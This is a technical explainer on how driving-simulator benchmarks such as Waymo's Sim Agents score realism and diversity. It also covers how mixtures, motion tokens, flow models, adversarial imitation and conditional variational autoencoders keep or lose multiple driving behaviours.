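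Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the benchmark's official page, lists two changes for 2025. A new feature records whether a vehicle ran a red light, and time to collision now applies only to vehicles. Scores from different years are therefore not comparable. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is hosting no formal challenge in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

The leading scores are very close. *Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) reported first place on the test set with 0.7878, and the ten other entries in its comparison ranged from 0.7814 to 0.7864.

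SUMO is an open-source traffic simulator that uses written rules to determine how cars follow, change lanes and give way. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) converted the WOMD scenes to SUMO's format and reported a score of 0.653 for SUMO under the 2024 rules. SMART, a learned simulator, scored 0.751, but it has about 8 million parameters, while SUMO has fewer than 100 adjustable ones.

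SUMO's score is 87% of SMART's, but its minADE was 5.83 metres, against 1.54 for SMART, so even its closest rollout was usually far from the recorded path. The scores are this close partly because bad simulators score well above zero, so their ratio doesn't measure relative realism. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse found that a policy that acted at random scored 0.454 on scenes where copies of the recording scored 0.820.

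Eight seconds is also a short test. When Liang extended the runs to 60 seconds, SUMO's off-road rate was 0.7% and SMART's was 2.1%, although SMART still had slightly fewer collisions.

### Averaging probabilities or their logarithms

Whether a likelihood score rewards the right frequencies depends on a detail of the averaging. Let q be the probability that a simulator gives to going straight at the 70/30 junction. Averaged over many recorded drivers, the logarithm of the probability it gave to what each driver did is

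0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)

This is highest at q = 0.7. Statisticians call such a score proper, meaning that the best expected score comes from giving the true probabilities. The average of the probabilities themselves is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This expression keeps rising until q = 1, so the best strategy is always to go straight.

| Simulator (straight/left) | Average log probability | Average probability |
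|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 50/50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 97/3 | −1.07 | 0.69 |
| 100/0 | −∞ | 0.70 |

Higher is better in both columns. The logarithmic score ranks the correct simulator first and the one that never turns last, while the average probability reverses that order.

WOSAC uses both kinds of average. According to Montali and colleagues, the score for one feature in one scene is

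m = exp( (1/T) Σₜ log q(xₜ) )

where q(xₜ) is the histogram's probability for the recorded value at step t. The software averages logarithms over time, but then exponentiates the result, and only afterwards averages over scenes. Writing mᵢⱼ for the score of feature j in scene i and wⱼ for the weight of that feature, the meta-metric is

M = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ mᵢⱼ

WOSAC rewards a simulator for matching how often each speed occurs within a scene, but it averages probabilities across scenes. A driver chooses between going straight and turning left only once per scene, so the average across scenes applies to that choice. Let q be the share of simulated drives that go straight. If the two manoeuvres produce clearly different turning rates, the histogram gives every value from a straight drive a probability proportional to q. Averaging over time keeps that factor of q, so the expected score is again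 linear in q. Other things being equal, the simulator scores highest if it always chooses the more common manoeuvre.

The metric also favours a simulator that never collides over one that collides as often as real drivers do. Suppose 2% of drivers collide in a given situation. A simulator that also collides 2% of the time has an expected collision score of 0.98² + 0.02², or 0.961, while one that never collides scores 0.98. Because collisions now carry a quarter of the total weight, removing them from the simulation would raise the meta-metric by about 0.005, nearly as much as the gap between first and last place in the comparison by Hwang and colleagues.

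Montali and colleagues report that several entrants in 2023 designed their methods to avoid collisions, and that one generated a scene again whenever road users collided. They warn that this cuts off the tail of the real distribution, which includes distracted drivers.

Montali and colleagues also found that the benchmark rewards diversity, since Wayformer scored 11% higher with 32 different rollouts than with 32 identical ones. The two results are compatible. Within a scene, the average of logarithms falls sharply if a recorded value lands in a nearly empty part of the histogram, and a little variety in speed and steering fills those gaps. The benchmark therefore rewards spread around the most likely manoeuvre, but not necessarily simulating a second manoeuvre at its true rate.

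### One recorded future per scene

Waymo acknowledges that an ideal test would compare all the futures that could follow from the same history, but each recording contains only one. Hwang and colleagues argue that scoring simulators against a single future cannot distinguish one that reproduces only the most common behaviour from one that is both realistic and varied.

Whether one recorded future per scene is enough to test a simulator depends on how the scores are averaged. With a logarithmic score, it is enough if there are many scenes. In a thousand similar approaches to the junction, about 700 recorded drivers go straight, and the 70/30 simulator gets the best total. With averaged probabilities, more scenes do not help, because the wrong simulator has the better expected score. Having one future per scene is therefore a problem for WOSAC largely because of the order in which it averages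 and exponentiates.

Averaging logarithms throughout would require far more rollouts to measure rare behaviour. A behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand is missing from 97% of sets of 32 rollouts, even if the simulator produces it at exactly the right rate. Its score would then depend mostly on the small constant that the software adds to empty bins.

Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, propose comparing each piece of simulated traffic with several similar recorded scenes. A neural network picks the scenes, so the result depends on how it measures similarity. Across 63 variants of two simulators, the method's scores correlated at 0.83 with WOSAC's, compared with 0.74 for scores based on the whole dataset. But agreement with WOSAC cannot show that the method avoids WOSAC's faults.

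### Separate features and a cooperative test vehicle

WOSAC also scores each feature separately for each road user, so it can miss unrealistic combinations of behaviour. Suppose oncoming drivers slow down only when the car opposite turns left across their path. A simulator could produce the correct numbers of left turns and slowing cars but pair them at random. Some cars would then slow when no car was turning, and others would fail to slow for a turning car. The collision and distance features would detect some of the failures to slow but little of the unnecessary slowing.

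The entrant controls both the autonomous vehicle and the surrounding traffic, and the benchmark scores both on how well they imitate the recording. It therefore never tests how simulated drivers respond to an unfamiliar vehicle, which they must do in a safety test. Montali and colleagues suggest adding driving policies that entrants have not seen.

### When the recording is wrong

Another criticism, from Cornelisse, is that the benchmark gives half its weight to collisions and road departures, where the recordings are least reliable. In 5,000 randomly chosen training scenes, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories included a collision and 16.3% went off the road. Cornelisse attributes nearly all the collisions to labelling errors, since the dataset shows ordinary driving.

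Cornelisse tested the effect on the score by switching off every collision and off-road flag in the recorded trajectories, to represent a driver who behaves like a human but makes no errors. The result scored 0.72, which would have placed 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. By the percentages above, removing those flags should lower the score by about 0.05 (a quarter of 4.2% plus a quarter of 16.3%), around eight times the spread among the leading entries.

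The experiment shows that labelling errors could easily affect the ranking, but it exaggerates the harm to real simulators. A rollout must start from the recorded position, so if a parked car already counts as off the road, any simulator that leaves it parked will match the label. Cornelisse is also mainly concerned with driving policies, for which avoiding human error is an advantage. A simulated road user should make human errors at the human rate, so a benchmark ought to penalise their absence, but WOSAC cannot separate real errors from labelling errors.

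The software also records only whether a rollout contains a collision, not how many. In Cornelisse's tests, adding one collision to every rollout lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while adding a collision at every step of a single rollout barely changed it.

Recordings can also omit the reason for a driver's action. Wang and colleagues describe a recorded car that slows down, probably for an obstacle the recording vehicle could not detect, and disappears from the data after about four seconds. Nothing blocks the road in the simulated version, but CAT-K still slowed and stopped in the middle of it, and scored 0.612. A version with their filter against irrational actions kept driving and scored 0.510.

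Wang and colleagues chose this case to explain why their filter lowered CAT-K's overall realism score from 0.765 to 0.719. But at least part of the drop may reflect a real loss of variety. With the filter, the average displacement error (ADE) fell from 3.88 to 3.55 metres, while the minimum across rollouts (minADE) rose from 1.99 to 3.34. The closest of the 32 rollouts was then hardly better than the average one, so the rollouts had probably become very similar.

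### A score that rewards collapse

In simulations longer than a few seconds, cars enter and leave the scene, and the simulator has to decide where. Xiao and colleagues examined a score that earlier work used for this, based on the distance from the autonomous vehicle at which cars appear or disappear. The score sorts distances into ten bins and computes

exp( average of log p(x) over the simulated events x )

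where p is the distribution of distances in real traffic. About 34% of real events fall in the outermost bin, because cars mostly enter and leave at the edge of the observed area. Xiao and colleagues showed that a simulator with every event in that bin scores 0.337, while one that matches the real distribution exactly scores only 0.157.

WOSAC asks how probable the real events are under the simulator. This score asks how probable the simulated events are in reality, and so never penalises a simulator for leaving something out. In the notation of KL divergence, the average of log p(x) over simulated events equals

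−KL(q ‖ p) − H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of the simulated distribution, a measure of its spread. A simulator can therefore raise its score by reducing its variety, even when that makes the match with real traffic worse. The problem is not hypothetical, because simulators that cannot add cars in the middle of a scene produce exactly this collapsed pattern. Xiao and colleagues left the two distance scores out of their overall metric and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence for the number of cars entering and leaving.

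### Measuring variety directly

Hwang and colleagues submitted the less varied of two versions of their simulator to WOSAC, because the leaderboard does not measure diversity. They propose a separate measure, Cross-Pair Diversity (CPD), which needs no recorded future. It starts from the distance between two rollouts, τ and τ′, of the same scene:

d(τ, τ′) = √( Σ_c (1/σ_c²) · (1/(N_c T)) Σᵢ Σₜ ‖pₜⁱ − p′ₜⁱ‖² )

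The inner sums run over the N_c road users of type c (vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians) and the T time steps. The positions of road user i at step t in the two rollouts are pₜⁱ and p′ₜⁱ. Dividing by σ_c², a fixed scale for each type, stops fast vehicles from drowning out pedestrians. With K rollouts per scene, CPD is the average over all pairs and then over all scenes:

CPD = average over scenes of [ 2/(K(K − 1)) · Σ_{k<k′} d(τ⁽ᵏ⁾, τ⁽ᵏ′⁾) ]

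CPD is zero when all rollouts are identical. Hwang and colleagues point out that a high value can mean that drivers choose different manoeuvres, but it can also mean that the simulator makes errors or drifts off course. A variant of their simulator that let cars and bicycles slide sideways had a higher CPD than the version with realistic steering (0.205 against 0.186), but a lower score for realistic motion.

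V-CPD, a validity-gated version of CPD, sets a vehicle's contribution to zero if it collides, or moves on or off the road, during a rollout. The rest of the formula stays the same, so violations can only lower the result. The check covers only vehicles, since pedestrians properly leave the road and walk close together. It removes spread due to crashes but not, for example, to sideways sliding within a lane.

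Neither version measures whether the frequencies are right. If a simulator chooses one of the two manoeuvres at the junction with probability q, two rollouts differ in manoeuvre with probability 2q(1 − q). This is 0.42 for the correct 70/30 split and 0.50 for an even one, so CPD ranks the 50/50 simulator above the correct one. Recorded traffic can't provide a target value either, because each scene has only one future and there are no pairs to compare.

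In 1,048 scenes, Hwang and colleagues also classified the autonomous vehicle's path in each of 64 rollouts by manoeuvre, such as going straight or making a U-turn, and computed the entropy of the mix. This measure distinguishes a change of manoeuvre from a small drift in position, but like CPD, it is highest when all manoeuvres are equally common. A logarithmic score on the recorded manoeuvres, averaged over many scenes, would be highest when the simulated frequencies match the true ones.

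## Which kinds of model can hold several behaviours at once?

A policy can avoid averaging if its output distribution can have more than one peak, which mixtures, motion tokens and flow models each allow in a different way. Adversarial imitation instead replaces the training signal, and it works with any form of policy. All four can represent a population of drivers who steer left (−1) or right (+1) around an obstacle, but each can still leave out one group or steer cars straight at the obstacle.

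### Mixtures

Bishop's remedy for averaging was a network that outputs several Gaussians and a weight for each. For an observed scene x and a future path y, the policy is

π(y | x) = Σₖ qₖ(x) mₖ(y | x)

Here mₖ is one Gaussian, called a component, and qₖ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. At the obstacle, two components with means of −1 and +1 and weights of ½ each reproduce the drivers' choice. To act, the policy draws a component according to the weights, then follows a path from it.

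Maximum likelihood divides each recording among the components according to how well each component fits it. Driving simulators usually use a simpler rule, "winner takes all", which assigns the whole recording to the closest component. Training then moves that component towards the recorded path and raises its weight.

A component that never wins a recording is never updated. Suppose the two components start at 0.5 and 3. The one at 0.5 is closer to both groups of drivers, so it wins every recording and moves to their mean, 0. It is still the closer one to both groups, so the other component stays unused at 3 and the policy still drives into the obstacle.

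Developers prevent this with anchors, which are fixed paths, such as a gentle left turn, found by clustering the recorded paths. Each component has its own anchor, and training assigns each recording to the component with the closest anchor, regardless of what that component currently predicts. With anchors at −1 and +1, each component trains on one group of drivers from the start.

In *UniMM*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared mixtures with and without anchors on WOMD. They trained on a fifth of the scenes and computed the WOSAC realism score on 150 others. With anchors, the best score rose steadily from 0.743 for 64 components to 0.757 for 2,048. Without anchors, it was 0.739 for three components, 0.741 for six and 0.736 for 16. These differences are small for 150 scenes, but when the models predicted only half a second ahead, increasing the components from three to 16 cut the score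 from 0.707 to 0.627.

The extra components made speeds and accelerations more realistic and brought the best predicted path closer to the recording. But the weights became less reliable, so the simulator sampled poor paths more often, and some vehicles overlapped. The extra components probably improved coverage but reduced realism.

### Motion tokens

A token policy chooses from a fixed list of actions or short movements, much as a language model chooses the next word. Because it is trained with cross-entropy, it learns a probability for each item on the list and does not average them. A longer manoeuvre is a sequence of tokens k₁, k₂, …, with probability

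P(k₁, …, k_T | x) = Πₜ P(kₜ | k₁, …, kₜ₋₁, x)

The simulator samples one token, moves the car, and samples the next from the updated scene.

Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues developed an early version for robots in *Behavior Transformers* (2022). They clustered the demonstrated actions into k bins and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the bin of the next action from recent observations. Because the bin centres alone are too coarse, a second output adds a correction to the centre of the chosen bin. Only the correction for the demonstrated bin counts towards the loss, so the left-hand and right-hand corrections are not averaged together.

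In one test, a robot arm had to push two blocks into two squares. The demonstrations varied which block came first and which square it went to. The Behavior Transformer pushed both blocks into place in 71% of 1,000 runs, while regression and five other methods never did. According to Shafiullah and colleagues, some of the other methods kept switching between modes.

That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of tokens, because the regression policy also had a simpler network. The regression policy that did well on BlockPush for Datres and colleagues used a transformer that predicted many actions at once.

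Behavior Transformers also distort the frequencies slightly. They replace cross-entropy with focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ log p, where p is the probability given to the demonstrated bin. This puts more emphasis on actions to which the policy gives low probability. At the 70/30 junction, cross-entropy is lowest when the policy goes straight 70% of the time. With γ = 2, a common setting, focal loss is lowest at about 58%, so simulated cars would turn left too often. Focal loss makes the policy more likely to keep a rare mode, but it reduces distributional realism.

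### Tokens as a special case of mixtures

Lin and colleagues show that a token policy is a mixture in which each component always returns its anchor unchanged. The policy therefore learns only the weights, and the training loss reduces to cross-entropy. Because of this, their framework, UniMM, covers most of the leading driving simulators. SMART, a token simulator from 2024, has 1,024 half-second tokens. MVTE, the 2023 challenge winner, has 64 one-second anchored components.

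Token simulators had scored higher than other mixtures. Experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest that this was mainly due to a side effect of turning recordings into tokens, though many researchers had credited the simulators' large vocabularies. No token matches a recorded movement exactly, so the converted path drifts slightly from the real one, and each later token has to correct for this drift. The policy therefore trains on slightly wrong positions, similar to those it will reach in closed loop. Without these positions, the score of a 2,048-token model fell from 0.759 to 0.667.

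Lin and colleagues then trained other mixtures on the same kind of data by replacing the recorded inputs with the model's own closest predictions. On the full test set, under the 2024 rules, a mixture with six components and no anchors scored 0.7628, and the 2,048-token model scored 0.7621. A mixture with anchored components that could also adjust their paths scored 0.7684.

Six components can be enough because the simulator selects one every half second, so an eight-second rollout has 16 choices and almost three trillion possible sequences. But equal scores do not show that the two models turn left equally often, because WOSAC is a poor test of how often a simulator selects each manoeuvre.

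### What tokens lose

A fixed vocabulary rounds every movement to the nearest token. If the available speeds are 10.0 and 10.5 metres per second, a driver holding a steady 10.2 is represented as alternating between the two, accelerating or braking at 1 metre per second squared. Hwang and colleagues argue that this rounding limits how varied a token simulator can be, however well it learns the probabilities.

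A learned correction reduces the rounding error but averages the actions within each bin. If the drivers who pass the obstacle on the left vary around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, training the correction with squared error moves the policy's output to their mean, so it steers at exactly −1 whenever it passes on the left. The policy keeps both modes but loses the differences between drivers in the same mode, which could include the difference between cautious and careless drivers.

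Implausible draws become more likely when a model samples many tokens in a row. If 1% of draws are implausible, 15% of 16-step rollouts contain at least one. Developers can avoid this by sampling only from the k most probable tokens, but this removes rare things that drivers really do along with the modelling errors. For example, if a simulator assigns a probability of 69.9% to going straight, 30% to turning left and 0.1% to running the red light, it will never run the light when k is 2.

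Most of these simulators, whether they use tokens or other mixtures, also draw each road user's next movement independently. Suppose two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one, and in the recordings either is equally likely to go first. If each car's movement is drawn independently, both go a quarter of the time and both wait another quarter. The cars can react at the next step, so shorter steps make this less harmful.

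### Chunks of actions

Short steps, however, give a policy more chances to switch between behaviours. At the obstacle, a policy that ignored its own past and chose left or right at random ten times a second would choose the same side for a whole second in only 0.2% of runs. Including recent motion in the input helps, because a car that has begun to move left looks different from one that has begun to move right. It helps less at the start, when the two still look alike.

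When a model predicts a chunk, a sequence of several actions, each choice lasts longer. *BehaviorGPT*, by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2024), predicts chunks with a mixture of 16 continuous components rather than the tokens its name suggests. It chooses a component for each road user and generates up to a second of motion from it. The paper compares chunks of different lengths. In each case, the model carries out the whole chunk before choosing again.

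| Chunk length | Realism score | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.678 | 2.38 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.727 | 1.56 m |
| 1 second | 0.734 | 1.52 m |

Longer chunks could have helped only because the model changed its choice less often. To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues had the one-second model discard the end of each chunk and choose again sooner. Choosing twice a second raised the score from 0.741 to 0.747, while choosing five times a second lowered it to 0.734. Predicting a full second therefore seems to help even when the simulator uses only half of it.

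Their explanation is that a model trained to predict the next tenth of a second can do well by copying the current motion, whereas predicting a whole second requires information about the road and the other drivers. Lin and colleagues similarly found that extending the prediction from half a second to two seconds improved every mixture they trained without using its own predictions as input, although the simulator carried out only the first half second of each prediction. Predicting further ahead brought little or no benefit.

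Chunks also delay reactions. If a van pulls out just after a one-second chunk begins, the policy cannot respond until the chunk ends. Turns and traits such as impatience last much longer than one second, so the policy must still infer earlier choices from the car's recent movement.

### Diffusion and flow matching

Diffusion and flow models do not need a list of components, because different values of the starting noise can lead to different modes.

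To train a flow model, one takes a recorded action a, draws noise u from a standard Gaussian, and blends them at a random time t between 0 and 1:

aₜ = (1 − t)u + ta

The network receives aₜ, t and the scene, and learns to predict the velocity a − u that leads from the noise u to the action a. To act, the policy draws new noise and follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1. Diffusion models also learn to remove noise step by step. Datres and colleagues used 10 steps for their flow policy and 100 for their diffusion policy.

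Because the training loss is squared error, the network learns the average velocity of the paths that pass through the same noisy point, and the point's position is evidence of where a path is going. Suppose the blended value halfway through is 0.3. It could have come from noise of −0.4 on its way to +1 or from noise of 1.6 on its way to −1. Noise of −0.4 is about 3.3 times as likely, so the average velocity is 0.47, towards the right. As t increases, the evidence becomes stronger. With perfect training, positive noise ends at +1 and negative noise at −1.

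At the 70/30 junction, the same process divides the noise unequally. If values above 0.52 lead to a left turn, 30% of draws produce a left turn. Developers sometimes rescale the noise to adjust how varied the rollouts are, but this can also change how often each turn occurs. Halving the noise in this example would cut left turns from 30% to 15%.

### How many modes can a smooth map hold?

The perfect map at the obstacle jumps from −1 to +1 as the noise crosses zero. A neural network is continuous, so it can only approximate the jump, and noise close to zero produces actions between the modes. Datres and colleagues proved a limit on how many modes such a map can hold:

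N ≤ 1 + ⌊ [2(√(2π) |Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π) τ)] · L/Δ ⌋

- N is the number of modes to which the policy gives a probability greater than τ in a particular state.
- τ is the threshold for counting a mode, for example 0.1.
- Φ⁻¹(τ) is the value below which a standard Gaussian falls with probability τ. For τ = 0.1 it is −1.28.
- L is the Lipschitz constant, the most that the map can stretch the distance between two noise values. A smoother map has a smaller L.
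- Δ is the distance between the two closest modes.
- The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number.

For τ = 0.1, the factor in front of L/Δ is about 33.6. If L/Δ is 0.1, the product is 3.36, which rounds down to 3, so the policy can hold at most four modes. The proof uses the fact that noise values leading to different modes must be at least Δ/L apart, and a Gaussian has limited probability to divide among widely separated regions.

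The limit is loose. With τ = 0.1, it allows two modes once L/Δ reaches 0.03, but L/Δ must reach about 0.39 for two modes to each have at least a tenth of the probability. A map that only just reaches that value still puts 80% of its actions between the modes.

Datres and colleagues call the actions between modes a bridge, and they derive a second bound that includes its probability B:

L · B ≥ (N − 1) · (Δ/2) · φ(Φ⁻¹(τ))

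Here φ is the height of the standard Gaussian curve. A policy with several modes must stretch the noise sharply or accept many invalid actions. For two modes and τ = 0.1, keeping the bridge to 1% requires L/Δ to be at least 8.8. Training methods that make a network smoother, often for stability, could therefore make it lose modes or produce actions that fall between them.

To test this, they took pairs of noise values that led to different routes in their navigation tasks and tried 101 values along the line between each pair. The table compares the flow policy's measured stretch with the minimum from the second bound, for τ = 0.01 and a bridge of 1%.

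| Task | Minimum L/Δ | Measured L/Δ | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes | 1.3 | 7.9 | 1.00 |
| Four routes | 4.0 | 17.7 | 0.99 |
| 16 routes (Radial) | 20 | 2.6 | 0.47 |
| 16 routes (Corridor) | 20 | 1.7 | 0.41 |

Almost none of the intermediate noise values produced an invalid path on the two easier tasks, but about half did on the two 16-route tasks. Averaged over three training runs, the success rates were 0.94 and 0.91 on the easier tasks and 0.49 and 0.44 on the 16-route tasks.

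The results fit the theory but do not show that smoothness caused the failures. The measured stretch is a lower bound on L, because a sharper jump could lie between the sampled points. Even the best policy on the 16-route tasks failed in almost half its runs, although it chose from discrete codes rather than continuous noise. It may have failed because it drew its codes uniformly and so could pick combinations rarely used in training. The tasks may also be hard for every kind of policy.

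### Flow models in traffic

A flow model isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary of movements, so it can also produce impossible ones, such as a car sliding sideways. In closed loop, that slide becomes part of the history the model predicts from, and its next prediction may be worse. Hwang and colleagues avoid this by passing each sampled action through a simple motion model, which lets cars and bicycles move only as their wheels allow and pedestrians step in any direction. The simulator plans two seconds ahead but replans every half second.

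They compared this flow model with three others on a sample of WOMD validation scenes, before doing any fine-tuning of their own. TrajTok is a 2026 simulator whose developers studied how best to build a token vocabulary. CPD is the average distance between rollouts of the same scene.

| Simulator | Representation | Realism score | CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Tokens | 0.7807 | 0.166 |
| TrajTok | Tokens | 0.7837 | 0.159 |
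| UniMM | Mixture | 0.7812 | 0.151 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Flow | 0.7836 | 0.186 |

The flow model matched TrajTok's realism with 17% more spread between rollouts. Hwang and colleagues also varied the number of tokens or anchors that the other simulators could sample from, and none matched the flow model's combination of realism and spread. This is good evidence that continuous actions preserve variety that tokens lose. But CPD does not measure whether the extra variety consists of different manoeuvres, or whether each manoeuvre occurs as often as it should.

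### Adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains the policy against a classifier, the discriminator D. The discriminator estimates the probability that a state and action came from the recordings, and the policy tries to raise that estimate for its own behaviour:

min over π, max over D: E_data[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))]

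The policy acts in closed loop during training, so it also learns from states that its own mistakes lead to. If p is how often a state-action pair occurs in the recordings and q how often the policy produces it, the best discriminator is

D(s, a) = p / (p + q)

When the two distributions match, D is ½ everywhere and no change to the policy can increase its reward. So in principle, GAIL reproduces every mode at its true frequency.

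Suppose, though, that the policy at the 70/30 junction now always goes straight. The discriminator gives going straight a score of 0.7/1.7, or 0.41, and would give a left turn a score of 1. A left turn would therefore earn a much higher reward, but the policy never makes one, so it never receives that reward. Even if the policy turned left once in every 1,000 rollouts on average, 37% of training batches of 1,000 rollouts would contain no left turn. Hwang and colleagues describe the same weakness in training with reverse KL, which also uses the policy's own samples.

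Ordinary GAIL trains the policy by reinforcement learning, which tries actions and reinforces those the discriminator scores well. Model-based GAIL instead uses a differentiable model of how actions change the scene to calculate how a small change in steering would affect the discriminator's score. This signal is more precise, but only about small changes. A policy that goes straight would have to pass through half-turns during training before it could learn to turn left, and no driver made those half-turns, so a good discriminator scores them close to zero.

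Training can also be unstable. If the policy goes straight too often, the discriminator lowers the score for going straight, and the policy may switch almost entirely to turning left. The discriminator then adjusts again, and the policy can keep swinging between the two modes without settling at 70/30.

There is some evidence of narrowing in traffic. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned SMART with DecompGAIL, a version of GAIL for scenes with many road users. They report that its realism score rose from 0.781 to 0.785, but its CPD fell from 0.166 to 0.142, the lowest in their comparison. CPD may have fallen because the model lost modes, or because fine-tuning removed errors that had spread the rollouts apart.

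A policy can reproduce every state-action pair at the right frequency and still miss differences between drivers. Suppose half the drivers on a road are impatient and half are patient, and all of them stop at the same red light. If the recorded state gives no indication of how each one drove before the light, the policy can choose "impatient" or "patient" again when the light turns green. The frequencies are still right, but many simulated drivers switch from patient to impatient, or the reverse, at the light. InfoGAIL, a later variant of GAIL, adds a latent variable that can keep each driver's style the same for the whole rollout.

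## How does a latent variable let one policy behave in many ways?

A policy with a latent variable receives two inputs, the observed state s and a code z. Every driver at the obstacle is in the same state, but if those who go left have a code of −1 and those who go right have a code of +1, the policy can output a different action for each group. Training with squared error then doesn't average the left and right actions together, because it averages only over drivers who share both a state and a code. Recordings contain no codes, so the model has to learn one for each recording unless a developer chooses a quantity to use as the code, such as each driver's route. The simulator also needs a source of new codes when it runs.

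### The conditional variational autoencoder

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) learns its codes with three parts.

1. The encoder receives the state and the action the driver took, which may be a whole future path. It returns a distribution over codes, q(z | a, s), usually a Gaussian.
2. The decoder is the policy. During training, it receives the state and a code drawn from the encoder's distribution, and predicts the action.
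3. The prior, p(z | s), supplies codes when the policy runs and there is no recorded action to encode. It can be a fixed Gaussian or a network that observes the state.

Training minimises

L = E[ ℓ(f(s, z), a) ] + β · E[ KL( q(z | a, s) ‖ p(z | s) ) ]

where f is the decoder and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The first term, the reconstruction loss, is low if the decoder can work out the action from the state and the code. The second is low if the encoder's codes look like codes from the prior. The weight β sets the balance between them.

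At the 70/30 junction with a standard Gaussian prior, an ideal encoder would assign codes above 0.52 to drivers who turned left and lower codes to drivers who went straight, just as a flow model divides its noise. A real encoder that returns one Gaussian per recording can only approximate this sharp division.

Every recorded left turn passes through the encoder, so a decoder that never turns left has a high reconstruction loss. With β = 1 and a decoder that outputs probabilities, L is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the recorded actions. Training then approximates maximum likelihood, which heavily penalises missing modes, though a larger β can remove this protection.

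### Posterior collapse

The second term of the loss is zero when the encoder returns the prior regardless of what the driver did. The code then contains no information about the action, so the decoder learns to ignore it and the policy averages, as ordinary regression does. Researchers call this posterior collapse because "posterior" is the statistical name for the encoder's distribution.

At the obstacle, a policy that ignores its code has a mean squared error of 1. A code that always identifies the driver's side removes this error, but it must contain at least log 2, or 0.69, nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The second term of the loss is then at least 0.69β, so when β exceeds 1.44, ignoring the code gives a lower loss than reproducing both sides perfectly.

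Rare behaviour is easier to lose. If only one driver in a thousand goes left, a policy that ignores the code has a mean squared error of 0.004, while identifying that driver takes an average of 0.0079 nats. Reproducing both behaviours perfectly is therefore worthwhile only when β is below about 0.5, roughly a third of the threshold for an even split.

Datres and colleagues proved a general version of this trade-off. To reproduce K equally common modes without error, the code must contain at least log K nats of information about the action beyond what the state provides. That is 1.39 nats for four modes and 2.77 for 16.

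There is also an upper limit. Let C be the loss of a policy with a collapsed code. Its second term is zero, so C does not depend on β. The best possible policy has a loss no higher than C, and its reconstruction loss cannot be negative, so β times its average KL divergence is at most C. That divergence is at least as large as the information in the code, which gives

log K ≤ I(A; Z | S) ≤ C/β

Here I(A; Z | S) is the information that the code contains about the action once the state is known. The left-hand inequality applies only if the policy recovers every mode perfectly, but Datres and colleagues derive a weaker requirement for policies that make some errors. Doubling β halves the upper limit, and when C/β falls below log K, no optimal policy can reproduce all the modes.

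They tested this on their navigation tasks with two and four routes. The table shows how much information the code contained about the route and how often the policy succeeded.

| β | Two routes: information (of 0.69) | Two routes: success | Four routes: information (of 1.39) | Four routes: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 77% | 1.39 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 97% | 1.27 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 90% | 0 | 0% |
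| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Collapse was abrupt on the four-route task, where success fell from 73% at β = 0.02 to zero at β = 0.04. For a policy that picks the right route at least 90% of the time, the theory rules out only values above 0.365 on this task, about nine times higher than 0.04. A β below the theoretical limit does not guarantee success, because the proof concerns the best possible policy, which training may not find. Datres and colleagues suggest watching the KL divergence during training and lowering β if the divergence settles below the information that the modes require.

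### The default setting in ACT

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) introduced ACT, a policy for two-armed robots. Datres and colleagues warn that ACT's default β of 10 is likely to produce single-mode policies. On their two-route task, C was 0.459, so a β of 10 would leave room for only 0.046 nats of information.

However, β values from different programs are hard to compare. If one program sums the reconstruction loss over 60 steps and another averages it, the same β has one-sixtieth as much influence in the first. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* also reports that the CVAE was essential for learning precise tasks from human demonstrations. That would be hard to explain if the code had contained no information.

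ACT does not vary its behaviour when it runs, whatever the value of β, because it sets the code to zero, the mean of the prior, instead of sampling one. *ACiT* (2026), a recent policy based on ACT, does the same. The code can account for differences between demonstrations during training, but the robot never reproduces those differences. This may matter little for robot tasks whose data have close to one mode per state. At the obstacle, however, if negative codes mean left and positive codes mean right, a code of zero is exactly on the boundary between them.

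### When the prior misses the learned codes

Too small a β causes the opposite problem. On the two-route task, when β was lowered from 0.01 to 0.001, the code still held full information about the route, but success fell from 97% to 77%. With so little weight on the second term, an encoder can put drivers who go left near −5 and drivers who go right near +5. The decoder reproduces both groups perfectly in training. After training, however, codes are drawn from a standard Gaussian prior, which almost never produces one beyond ±3. The decoder has never trained on the codes it now receives, so its actions may be arbitrary.

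The average KL divergence in the loss is the sum of two quantities:

E[ KL( q(z | a, s) ‖ p(z | s) ) ] = I(A; Z | S) + E[ KL( q(z | s) ‖ p(z | s) ) ]

Here q(z | s) is the distribution of the encoder's codes pooled over all drivers in state s. The last term is the mismatch between this distribution and the prior. A developer would like to reduce only that term, but β also penalises the information that separates the modes.

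Some methods therefore compare only the pooled codes with the prior. Drivers who pass the obstacle on the left could have all the negative codes, and those who pass on the right all the positive ones. The pooled codes would match a Gaussian prior exactly, and each code would still indicate which side the driver chose.

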